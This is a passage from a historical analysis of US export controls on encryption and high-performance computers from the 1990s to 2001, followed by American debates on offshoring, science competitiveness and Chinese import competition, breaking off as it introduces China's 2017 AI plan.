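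Companies could therefore freely export only products with weak encryption. The Council's committee found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and supposed it was a political compromise. Many people outside government suspected that the NSA allowed exports of 40-bit products because it could break their encryption.

The limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where the law allowed any strength. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with keys of up to 128 bits. It limited the free version to 40 bits because foreigners could download it, and far more Americans used the free version than the boxed one. Software companies made about half their sales abroad and often preferred to support a single version everywhere. The FBI told the Council that export controls might well have slowed the sale of encryption at home.

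### The industry's case and the government's reply

The software industry argued that export controls would make American companies lose foreign sales without denying anyone strong encryption. American companies led the world in software, but their foreign customers increasingly wanted strong encryption, and even those who bought a program for other reasons saw its absence as a defect. Because the mathematics was public, foreign companies could supply the encryption that American companies could not. Customers would then buy from those companies, and so could any spy or terrorist.

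Companies also argued that they could not win back a lost market later, because a business that has filled one document-sharing system with its files seldom replaces it with a slightly better one. The Council's committee accepted this point and cited how quickly Microsoft had displaced IBM in the 1980s. It added that the government would lose as well, because American exporters showed the NSA how their products worked and foreign companies would not.

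Intelligence officials replied to the committee that the controls would delay a loss they expected anyway, since in the long run they would lose some access to foreign communications whatever the rules. Export controls could not affect the major powers, which already wrote their own codes. But many other targets used whatever came with their computers, and more than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States. As long as American products lacked strong encryption, most of these targets' messages would remain readable. The FBI similarly worried that secure encryption would keep it from understanding criminals' calls and files even when it had a court order.

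The government's aim of delaying the spread of strong encryption abroad explains why prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann from 1993 to 1996, even though someone else had posted his encryption program, PGP, online. The National Research Council held that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat but that 20 million might.

This reply depended on American dominance as much as the complaint did. If foreign companies had already been selling equally good word processors and browsers with strong encryption, holding back Microsoft and Netscape would not have delayed anyone. The two sides disagreed mainly about how long the American lead would survive the controls, which depended on whether foreign competitors were appearing.

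### The search for foreign competitors

The Commerce Department and the NSA looked for foreign competitors to American encryption software in a study that they finished in July 1995 and published in January 1996 without its classified parts. The White House had ordered the study in late 1994 to keep a promise by Vice President Al Gore. Gore made the promise after Representative Maria Cantwell, whose constituents in Washington State included Microsoft, introduced a bill to move mass-market encryption software to the Commerce list. Testimony by the department's under secretary in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (Reinsch, 1996) describes the study's methods. Commercial officers in 31 American embassies reported on local demand and the American share of the market. NSA codebreakers examined 28 foreign products. The department also sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies and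 posted it on the internet, but received only 36 replies.

The study found that nearly all general-purpose programs with encryption, such as word processors and databases, were American, and that the controls had so far had little effect on their sales. American makers of specialised security products faced real competition from Britain, Germany and Israel, and many could not sell abroad at all because customers would not buy products with weak security. In about half of the countries surveyed, local sources thought the controls had reduced the American market share. The other main producing countries also restricted encryption exports to some extent.

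The NSA was not a neutral judge, since it helped to run the controls, but these findings partly supported both sides. The small number of replies is harder to interpret. Reinsch concluded that many companies were unwilling or unable to estimate their losses. The Council's committee heard in confidence from companies that feared open criticism would harm their next licence application. Both explanations may be true, in which case the questionnaire probably missed some of the companies with the strongest complaints.

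Trade associations supplied larger figures, which the National Research Council collected:

| Published by | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey by the National Computer Security Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue at risk because companies could not sell products with DES or similar encryption worldwide | $6–9 billion |
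| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Possible loss in 2000 on encryption products | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Possible loss in 2000 on computer systems sold with them | $30–60 billion |

All of these figures reached the public through associations whose members wanted looser controls. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies, released the study as its own. A January 1996 news story, which a Netscape employee forwarded to a mailing list (Bridges, 1996), reported only the top of the range, a loss of up to 30 per cent of $200 billion in sales, or $60 billion, which is 375 times the known losses of 1993.

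Much of the variation in estimates of lost sales depends on what counts as the lost product. Suppose a foreign bank would have bought 1,000 copies of a $300 program but wants strong encryption, a feature worth $10 a copy. If the bank buys a foreign program instead, the American seller loses $300,000. If it buys the American program anyway and adds a foreign encryption product, American industry loses about $10,000. Lost sales are also hard to count because sellers rarely learn why they lost an order, and some customers never ask an American company for a price. Sometimes the cause is clear but has little to do with intelligence gathering. One American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, and the State Department delayed the licence over China's human rights record until a Swiss company won the contract.

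The National Research Council could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100. It put the minimum at a few hundred million dollars a year, which it called significant and likely to grow but too small to decide the policy. This seems a fair reading, and it came from an unusually mixed committee, which the Defense and Commerce departments paid for. The committee's sixteen members included a retired NSA official, the cryptographer Martin Hellman, and the software executive Ray Ozzie, who had presented the Business Software Alliance's estimate to Congress. The thirteen members with security clearances said that the secret material was not essential to the argument.

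The committee found merit in both arguments. The controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because few foreign companies offered it inside general-purpose programs. But they also risked creating foreign competitors that did. Earlier studies had found that strong foreign rivals tended to emerge in several industries around the time Washington enforced strict controls, though the committee noted that this correlation did not prove the controls were the cause. It recommended relaxing but not abolishing the controls, starting with free export of 56-bit DES.

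The most extensive count of foreign products came three years later. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) extended a survey that a security company had begun in 1993. The researchers appealed for information on internet forums, read trade magazines and searched the web. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used algorithms stronger than DES. The total had been 656 eighteen months earlier. The researchers worked at George Washington University and Network Associates, an American company that sold security software. Americans for Computer Privacy, which lobbied for looser controls, paid part of the cost.

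A count of products is weak evidence about competition, because it gives a program with ten users the same weight as one with ten million. The National Research Council had examined brochures and manuals from an earlier stage of the survey and found serious flaws, such as a British product that accepted single-character keys, although it doubted that specialised American products were better on average. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American quality to be comparable. Totals also depend on the search method. The Intercept's *New Survey Suggests U.S. Encryption Ban Would Just Send Market Overseas* (2016) reports a later count of at least 865 products worldwide, a little over 500 of them foreign. The foreign count is well below the 1999 figure, although encryption use had grown enormously since then.

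The 1999 survey's examples of individual companies are more persuasive than its total. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software and earned no more than a tenth of its revenue from encryption. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that gave exported 40-bit browsers 128-bit protection. The industry had warned that foreign companies would use the gap in American products to enter a market and then sell other things there, as Brokat did. But Brokat led in one niche, and American companies continued to dominate the world software market. Their later success does not show that the warnings were wrong, since the government had by then removed most of the controls.

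### What each side assumed about American standing

Both sides assumed that the United States was ahead. Reinsch called it the world's leading producer of information technology and said that policy must help it "retain this leading position". The National Research Council wrote that the current policy threatened to erode American companies' "undeniable strengths" abroad. *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe 1998), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, was one of the few dissents. Its position was also an argument against the controls, since the United States cannot withhold what others make equally well.

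The lead explanation therefore fits this dispute better than the decline explanation. Companies did warn of decline, but they expected Washington to cause it, whereas Feigenbaum and Yourdon had feared the skill of foreign engineers. The companies did not say that any rival state was winning. The countries with the most products in the 1999 survey, Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia, were all American allies. China hardly figured in the argument, except as a market and sometimes as a partner. In 1996 the American company RSA Data Security announced that it would help fund Chinese government scientists to develop encryption software that might be stronger than anything the company could freely export.

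The National Research Council wrote that the American economy had gone from "unquestionably dominant" to important but not dominant. The change did not alarm the Council, which treated it as a reason to adapt to a world in which American companies depended on foreign partners and customers.

The interest explanation also has support, since software companies wanted sales and the NSA wanted to be able to read messages. Each presented its own interest as a national one. The companies said their leadership was part of national security, and the government said its controls could protect that leadership.

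### From the Clipper chip to the rules of January 2000

The Clinton administration first tried to allow strong encryption while preserving government access. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a spare key for use with legal authority, an arrangement called key escrow. The standard was voluntary, but companies and privacy groups opposed it, and foreign buyers had reason to avoid a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. In 1995 the administration offered to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if the spare keys were held in escrow. It later renamed the idea "key recovery" and let private companies hold the keys.

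In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department, as the industry had long asked. But his order removed much of the advantage of the transfer by exempting encryption from the usual rules on foreign availability. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, declared that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. Commerce could still consider the availability of foreign products but did not have to act on it. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy.

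The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes the later changes. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. In 1998 the administration dropped that condition and allowed exports of stronger encryption to insurers, medical users and online merchants. It also tried to get other supplier countries to adopt similar controls, and in December 1998 the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits.

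In September 1999 the administration gave up most of the remaining limits. Under the rules that took effect in January 2000, companies could export encryption of any key length to almost any private buyer after a single technical review, except in seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government kept the power to review products before sale, receive reports after export, and license sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

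Competition was only one of the pressures behind this change. Privacy groups had opposed both the controls and key recovery from the start, on the grounds that people have a right to communicate without the state listening. That argument did not depend on whether foreign companies made encryption. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by the civil-liberties coalition GILC, called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption.

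Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, took the free-speech argument to court in 1995. He wanted to publish an encryption method and a program that carried it out, and to discuss both at public meetings. He argued that the government could not require him to get a licence to speak. The controls were hard to defend on this point because the State Department had allowed the export of a textbook with encryption programs printed in it but not of a disk with the same programs. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the form in which people write programs, counts as speech under the First Amendment. Clinton's order that November treated encryption software as something to control for its function, not for any information in it. The order changed the regulations shortly before Patel ruled again, and Bernstein's case continued against the new ones. In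 May 1999 a federal appeals court held that they too were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, although courts elsewhere had rejected similar claims.

Congress was also pressing for change. According to Senate testimony, a 1999 Senate bill would have allowed companies to export strong encryption wherever foreign products matched it. This would have restored the test that Clinton had set aside. The House armed services and intelligence committees preferred much stricter versions of a similar bill, and neither bill became law.

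The court ruling, the bills and the count of foreign products all came within a few months of the September announcement, so their timing cannot show which mattered most. The lawsuits do seem to have had some effect, because the January 2000 rules included a wider exemption for source code, which the administration had expanded after companies and privacy groups criticised its first draft. Lost sales can explain why it relaxed controls on commercial products, but they do not easily explain why it did the same for code that people like Bernstein wanted to publish for free.

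## Computer export controls under Clinton, 1993 to 2001

While the Clinton administration was defending its controls on encryption, it kept loosening those on fast computers. It revised the computer limits six times between 1993 and January 2001, and the Defense Department came to support the industry's case. The administration already treated China as a risky destination for fast computers, and in May 1999 a congressional committee accused China of using them in its nuclear weapons programme. Five weeks later, officials announced that China could buy faster computers without a licence, and argued that such sales helped keep the United States ahead.

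### Speed limits and country tiers

The rules measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The figure came from a fixed formula and described what the hardware could do in principle, not how fast it ran a particular program. A computer with several processors scored slightly less than the sum of its chips. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, includes manufacturers' estimates of 1,283 MTOPS for one Intel Pentium III chip, 4,584 for four together and 8,983 for eight.

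In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the limit to 1,500. From January 1996 the limit also depended on the country. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), officials sorted countries into four tiers by their relations with the United States, their record on agreements against the spread of weapons, and the risk that a computer would be passed on to someone else. Western Europe, Japan and a few other allies in the first tier could buy any computer without a licence. Buyers in the second tier, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. The fourth tier, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, faced a near-total embargo.

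China was in the third tier, along with Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and 45 other countries. For these countries, the rules set separate limits for civilian and military buyers. A Chinese bank could buy a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but a Chinese military laboratory needed a licence for anything above 2,000. The seller had to determine whether a buyer was civilian or military.

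The tiers ranked countries by the danger of weapons spreading, not by technological rivalry. Japan, the only serious foreign competitor in high-performance computers, was in the first tier.

### Diversions and the notification law

Some buyers evaded the rules. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that after Washington had refused several sales to Russia for nuclear purposes, Russia evaded the licence requirement to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. GAO (1998) noted that an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million for 17 violations. Russia eventually agreed to move the machines to a commercial computing centre. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer that a Hong Kong distributor had sold without a licence turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. It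 went back to the United States that November.

Congress responded the same month in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. Companies now had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier, even to a civilian. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the company needed a licence. The act also required officials to check on the computers after delivery. To raise the notification level, the president had to justify the change to Congress and then wait six months.

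These reviews stopped some sales. GAO examined 939 notices and found that agencies had objected to 101, and that only 16 of those sales later received a licence. But most exports went through. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers and upgrades for the third tier, and China received 1,924 of them. Only 48 of the Chinese approvals, or 2.5 per cent, had needed a licence because the buyer or use might be sensitive, compared with 79 of India's 113.

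The low Chinese figure may mean that few buyers had military connections, or that American officials knew little about them. China agreed to let American officials check on delivered computers only in 1998, after 15 years of negotiation. Few visits followed, and they stopped after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had passed technology to China. The inquiry grew to cover computers and nuclear secrets, and the committee published a declassified report on 25 May 1999. It judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, and feared that American machines would help China exploit stolen warhead designs without new tests. The committee wanted an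 annual intelligence assessment of computer exports to China, and lower speed limits on the computers exported if China refused proper inspections.

Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, disputed the committee's account of Chinese policy and its allegations about stolen weapons information. The committee itself admitted that it had limited information about how China used American computers. It wrote that a full three-dimensional simulation of a warhead needed at least a million MTOPS, about 100 times the speed of the fastest American computers it knew China to have received. It was unsure how useful machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS would be. Its most persuasive point was that the US government could not find out how China used the computers, because an inspector could confirm that a computer was in the right building but not what it was calculating.

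### The briefing of July 1999

The administration had planned to raise the limits in early 1998 but waited for the scandals to pass. On 1 July 1999 the president's chief of staff, John Podesta, announced the change with Commerce Secretary William Daley and Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre. The limit for civilian buyers in the third tier rose at once from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. The military limit was to rise from 2,000 to 6,500 after the six-month wait.

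In the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (1999), Podesta's main example was a laptop that would exceed 2,000 MTOPS and go on sale that autumn for a few thousand dollars. Daley showed reporters a PlayStation that would also come under the old limits. Officials called such products commodities and said nobody could track goods that sold in the hundreds of thousands every month.

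Officials based the new limits on Intel's product plans rather than on what a weapons designer needed. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) reported that the security agencies had found no speed at which computers became militarily useful. A Pentium chip expected in mid-2000 would give 6,250 MTOPS in a computer with four processors and 12,251 in one with eight. Officials believed that buyers could easily assemble and maintain the smaller machine but would depend on the manufacturer for the larger one, which gave Washington some information about how they used it.

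Hamre's reason was that American engineers had designed the stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine, and that a slower computer "just" has to work longer. If speed were the only difference, a calculation that took a 12,300-MTOPS computer one day would take a 2,000-MTOPS computer about six days. Hamre accepted that computing power made a big difference to some work, such as nuclear simulation, and said that the government would still control the most powerful machines.

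### Selling to stay ahead

The officials also argued that exports made the country safer. Daley said that American computer companies made more than half of their sales abroad. He argued that losing foreign customers would reduce their earnings and leave them less to spend on research. That would weaken the next generation of computers, which the armed forces and intelligence agencies needed to keep their own lead. Hamre agreed that the Pentagon benefited from "having the strongest computer industry in the world". In *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, Clinton (1999) likewise called a strong high-tech industry a national security interest.

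Podesta estimated that under the old limits American companies could lose nearly $4 billion in sales over four years, because more of their products would need licences. He did not explain how the administration arrived at the figure. McLoughlin and Fergusson put American exports of computers and components at $24 billion in 2004, so a loss of $1 billion a year would have been about 4 per cent of the 2004 total.

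The argument is plausible, but the third tier was a small part of the market. GAO calculated that it took 6 per cent of American high-performance computer exports between January 1996 and September 1997. The Commerce Department later put the tier's share at 5 to 10 per cent of total sales. If a company made a tenth of its sales there, lost them all, and kept spending the same proportion of its revenue on research, its research budget would fall by a tenth. The real loss would have been smaller, because a licence requirement delayed sales more often than it prevented them. The argument was stronger for the second tier, which was growing quickly, and for the future, since the third tier included China and India.

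### The auditors' objections

The 1997 act required the president to tell Congress, for any new limit, whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, what military uses such computers might have, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO found that Clinton's report of July 1999 covered the first two points and replaced the third with the argument about a strong computer industry. The Defense and Commerce departments replied that the military's reliance on that industry was the most serious security issue. GAO agreed that the industry mattered, but Congress had asked what other countries' armed forces could do with the computers.

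Computers below the new civilian limit may have been useful for military work. A study that the two departments had sponsored listed the computing power behind particular American projects. Designers of a new strike aircraft used machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and some submarine design work needed 8,000 to 9,000, both below the limit.

GAO also thought the president's report exaggerated foreign competition. In an earlier study, it had found only three companies outside the United States that competed worldwide. All three were Japanese, and Japan had its own export controls. Podesta had warned at the briefing that companies from Europe, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea would soon have 22 per cent of the world market for business computers, which would still leave more than three-quarters to others, mostly American companies.

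Computers had become hard to control mainly because American companies sold so many of the parts. Washington let them export most processors freely, and buyers in third-tier countries could use these to build or upgrade computers. GAO accepted this but was not convinced that eight-processor computers were already commodities. The industry expected to sell fewer than 200,000 of them in 2000, and customers had to return to the manufacturer to add a chip. The administration had never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", so Congress could not check its judgement.

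### From 12,300 to 85,000 MTOPS

After July 1999 the administration reviewed the limits about every six months. The table gives the speed in MTOPS above which a buyer needed a licence.

| Announced | Third tier, civilian | Third tier, military | Second tier | Main reason for the third-tier limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | Advances in computing and the end of the Cold War |
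| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 20,000 | Computers with four and eight Pentium chips, expected in 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 33,000 | Faster chips in ordinary computers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 45,000 | Eight-processor machines now as easy to assemble as four-processor ones |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | No limit | Speed that unskilled users could reach by linking uncontrolled computers |

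The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (February 2000) reported that the chips in standard personal computers had become eight times faster since the 1995 decision. A second White House paper with the same title (August 2000) reported a sixteenfold increase. The administration then abolished the distinction between civilian and military buyers because its reasoning about four and eight processors no longer held.

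Clustering was a harder problem for export controls than faster chips. A limit on single machines does not stop a user from networking many ordinary computers and splitting a calculation among them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for one machine was 28,000. It included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. But scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that such systems were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule the work and move the data by hand.

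On 10 January 2001, ten days before it left office, the administration announced that it had found "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware". It merged the second tier into the first and set the third-tier limit at 85,000 MTOPS, more than forty times the military limit of a year earlier (White House, *Export Controls on High Performance Computers*, 2001). It wanted to remove most hardware controls, including those on China, but the 1997 act required some limit in MTOPS, so it asked Congress to repeal that part of the act. The House rejected repeal by 217 to 207 in 2003.

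The Pentagon had itself reached this conclusion after an 18-month review, and now wanted to protect software instead. At the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), a reporter objected that software crosses borders more easily than computers. The officials replied that they meant specialised programs for designing and operating weapons, which were mostly based on classified test data and, unlike the encryption in a web browser, were not sold commercially.

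GAO told the Senate in March 2001 that the new limits were "not adequately justified", although it had called the controls ineffective a month earlier. The two findings are compatible because a control that some buyers can evade may still slow others down, and the administration had not estimated how much the controls did so.

### What officials believed about the American lead

All sides took American leadership in computers for granted. The auditors thought some controls might still work because American companies dominated the market, while the administration thought the companies would stay dominant only if they could sell freely. According to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1999), a report by the American-funded broadcaster, the July decision showed how far ahead the United States was, since in much of the world "commodity" still meant oil or grain.

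This supports the version of the lead explanation that favours promoting American products abroad. Officials warned of decline, but they expected American rules to cause it, as the software companies did in the encryption dispute. They discussed China as a military danger and a growing market, but hardly ever as a maker of computers. In January 2001, Podesta still spoke of keeping the American industry "first in the world".

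The companies had an obvious interest in higher limits. After months of lobbying, 79 members of Congress wrote to Clinton in June 1999 to ask for them, and a Commerce official told RFE/RL that the administration was basically doing what they had asked. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* lists the Republican Senate leader, Trent Lott, and the presidential candidate George W. Bush among those who wanted to help the industry. Christopher Cox also wanted to help it, so a politician could be alarmed about Chinese weapons and still support computer exports. Self-interest explains the Pentagon's position less well. The Pentagon bought American computers, but it was also giving up its power to review their sale, and in 1999 it had insisted on keeping a separate military limit and had refused to let the limits rise automatically.

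At a Senate Governmental Affairs Committee hearing in March 2001, published as *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), Senator Fred Thompson, a Tennessee Republican, attacked the argument that American companies had to sell abroad to stay ahead. Sales to third-tier countries brought in so little money that he doubted the armed forces would suffer if companies could not reinvest the profits. By the industry's reasoning, he said, the country "must jeopardize its national security in order to improve its national security". His objection is strong for sales at the time but weaker for future sales, which he acknowledged were the industry's real concern.

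His Republican colleague Robert Bennett of Utah responded with a different warning, that if Washington withheld American chips, the Chinese would use their own and then "take our markets away from us". The administration had not warned of a Chinese competitor, and there was little evidence of one yet. The Cox committee had found that China had no real high-performance computer industry and built its few machines with American chips.

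The new Bush administration made a similar case when it raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. Industry representatives had told defence officials that China was the key long-term market and that foreign companies would capture it. The administration said that ten companies, five of them wholly foreign, would soon be selling computers of that speed. GAO contacted the companies for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, the American company Unisys, was making such a machine.

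## From offshoring to the first warnings of an AI race with China, 2001 to 2021

China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, a few weeks before the Bush administration raised the limit on computer exports again. American officials still saw China mainly as a large market with a dangerous army. By 2021 they described it as the country most likely to overtake the United States in technology. The change was slow, and in the early 2000s Americans who feared for their technology jobs worried mostly about India.

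### Offshoring in 2003 and 2004

After the technology boom ended in 2000, American companies looked for savings, and better telecommunications let them move programming and other office work to India. In 2002 the research company Forrester forecast that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015. Gregory Mankiw, President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser, said in February 2004 that offshoring was a new form of trade and probably a benefit in the long run. Politicians of both parties attacked him for it.

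Edward Yourdon had predicted the end of the American programmer in 1992 and withdrawn the prediction in 1996. Yourdon (2003), in *What the Wall Street Journal Didn't Say*, reported calls from "curious journalists and unemployed programmers" who wanted to hear about it again. His new book, *Outsource*, came with a milder forecast. In Datamation's *American Programmers Still Alive and Kicking*, he noted that most research companies expected 10 to 30 per cent of technology jobs to move abroad and none expected 80 per cent. He thought the losses would fall mainly on beginners and the least skilled, and advised students to combine computer science with law or biology. He added that tighter visa rules encouraged outsourcing companies to keep Indian programmers in India, though many had previously worked in the United States.

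The effects seem to have been small. The economists Runjuan Liu and Daniel Trefler, in a study cited in *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013), estimated that outsourcing services to China and India between 1996 and 2006 hardly changed American workers' employment or earnings. The dispute was mostly between American workers and American employers, who were saving money, so it did not look much like a race between countries.

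### The Gathering Storm report

In 2005, Senators Lamar Alexander and Jeff Bingaman asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for the ten most important steps to keep the country competitive. A committee of 20 led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, had ten weeks to answer and released its report that October. The National Academies published the final edition as *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* (2007).

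The committee wrote that the US economy was doing well and that the country still led in many fields of research, but that the foundations of this lead were "eroding at a time when many other nations are gathering strength". It feared that the country could lose its lead in science abruptly and have difficulty regaining it. The committee named China and India among dozens of competitors, and it expected stronger science abroad to benefit the world economy.

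Its proposals were those the decline explanation would predict. It recommended recruiting 10,000 science and mathematics teachers a year and increasing federal spending on basic research by 10 per cent a year for seven years, which would almost double it. It also called for more foreign scientists to stay in the country, and for fewer export rules for foreigners in American laboratories who used equipment that anyone could buy abroad.

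The committee supported its warning with several pages of indicators. American trade in high-technology goods had gone from a surplus of $54 billion in 1990 to a deficit of $50 billion in 2001. American companies' share of the most advanced chipmaking capacity had halved since 2001. Federal funding for the physical sciences, as a share of the economy, was 45 per cent lower in 2004 than in 1976. Other indicators had little to do with science, such as General Motors spending more on healthcare than on steel. The National Academies reported in a later chapter, but not among the indicators, that the United States invested almost 7 per cent of its output in research, software and higher education in 2000, well above the European and Japanese shares.

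The count of engineers attracted more criticism than any other indicator. Astronomy magazine reported that the first edition gave more than 600,000 new engineering graduates a year in China, 350,000 in India and about 70,000 in the United States. Inside Higher Ed traced the Chinese figure to a 2002 speech by the head of Cadence, which sells chip-design software. Researchers at Duke University contacted more than 300 Chinese and Indian universities and found that the three countries were counting different things. Nearly half of the Chinese degrees took only two or three years. The Duke sociologist Gary Gereffi added in The Christian Science Monitor's *Does the US face an engineering gap?* that the Chinese total included car mechanics.

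The researchers then counted only four-year degrees in engineering, computer science and information technology, and published the results in *Issues in Science and Technology* as "Where the Engineers Are". Their latest figures were about 361,000 graduates for China, 170,000 for India and 134,000 for the United States. This count reduced China's lead over the United States from nearly nine to one to less than three to one. Since China had more than four times as many people, the United States produced more of these graduates per person. The final edition of *Gathering Storm* used similar numbers.

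The Duke researchers also surveyed 58 American companies that sent engineering work abroad. They found no sign of a shortage of engineers at home. The companies went abroad mainly to save money, and more American graduates would not have changed that. Employers in China told the researchers that they trusted graduates of only 10 to 15 universities. The researchers still saw some reason to worry, because China was pulling ahead in engineering doctorates and they expected companies to move research and design abroad next.

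Some of the other corrections in the National Academies' *July 2008 Revisions* (2008) strengthened the evidence of American decline and others weakened it. The revisions lowered the mathematics ranking of American 15-year-olds from 24th of 40 countries to 27th of 39. The committee had also written that American universities awarded almost twice as many physics degrees in 1956 as in 2004. *July 2008 Revisions* changed this to a comparison of physics degrees as a share of all degrees, which can halve without any fall in the number of physicists.

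*U.S. Competitiveness in Science and Technology* (Galama and Hosek 2008), a RAND study for the Defense Department, concluded that the United States still led the world and had kept pace with or outgrown other countries on several measures. ITIF, a Washington institute for technology policy, replied that the study had serious flaws. Their remedies still overlapped, since Galama and Hosek also recommended better schools and easier immigration for skilled workers.

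### Factory jobs and Chinese imports

There was better evidence that foreign competition hurt factory workers than that it hurt programmers. Between 1991 and 2007, Chinese goods rose from 0.6 to 4.6 per cent of American spending on goods, while the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell from 12.6 to 8.4 per cent. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the imports, Autor and colleagues compared 722 local labour markets, some of which made goods that China exported in large quantities, such as furniture and toys. American demand could also have raised imports, so they used the growth of Chinese sales to other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from changes in China.

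Autor and colleagues found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Imports grew by $1,839 per worker between 2000 and 2007, which implies a fall of 1.1 points. They attributed 48 per cent of that fall, or about 0.53 points, to changes in China. The share fell by 2 points in total, so on this estimate Chinese competition caused about a quarter of the decline in those years. It caused about a fifth of the decline from 1990 to 2007, or 1.53 million lost jobs.

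Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s*, estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that employment and incomes in the places exposed to this competition were still lower in 2019, although the surge in imports had levelled off in 2010.

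The national totals are much less certain than the local harm. *You Autor Know* (2025), from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that a comparison between places can show only that some did worse than others. If cheap Chinese parts helped factories everywhere, the comparison would miss that gain. The paper also lists several later studies that cut the estimated local effect by about half, and one suggesting that American exports to China offset much of the loss. Autor and colleagues had stated that their total assumed an effect on the whole country, and thought this realistic because China sold so much more to the United States than it bought.

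This research gave Americans reason to believe that China was gaining at their expense before anyone compared the two countries' AI, though none of it was about computing. A belief like that is one version of the decline explanation.

### Supercomputers and chips, 2015 to 2017

In 2015 the Commerce Department refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that ran on American chips and was then the fastest in the world. It also restricted American sales to four Chinese supercomputing institutions because it believed they had used American parts in work on nuclear explosives. The Clinton administration had concluded in 2001 that it could not usefully control computer hardware, but the concern about nuclear weapons was familiar from the 1990s. China's position had changed more, since it now owned the leading supercomputer, and in June 2016 it unveiled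 a faster one, Sunway TaihuLight, with processors of its own design. The refusal may have sped up the switch to Chinese processors, but Chinese engineers had been working on them for years.

In January 2017, President Obama's science advisers addressed commercial rivalry with China in *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors*. Paul Otellini, a former head of Intel, helped lead the work. The advisers argued that the American industry was ahead but that Chinese industrial policy threatened it, citing mainly the more than $100 billion that the Chinese government was directing into chips. Chinese chipmakers were still well behind, so the advisers' worry was what this money might buy. They wanted Washington to resist unfair Chinese policies but thought the United States would succeed only if it innovated faster.

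### China's AI plan and its American readers

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for AI with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and noted that developed countries were already adopting national strategies, so the State Council too justified its programme partly by what rivals were doing. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan claimed that China led the world in speech and image recognition and ranked second in scientific papers and patents. It also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in theory and core algorithms and was behind in high-end chips.

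Four months later Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, summarised the plan for an audience in Washington. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published the transcript as *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017).

| Date | The plan's target | Core AI industry, in yuan | Schmidt's summary |
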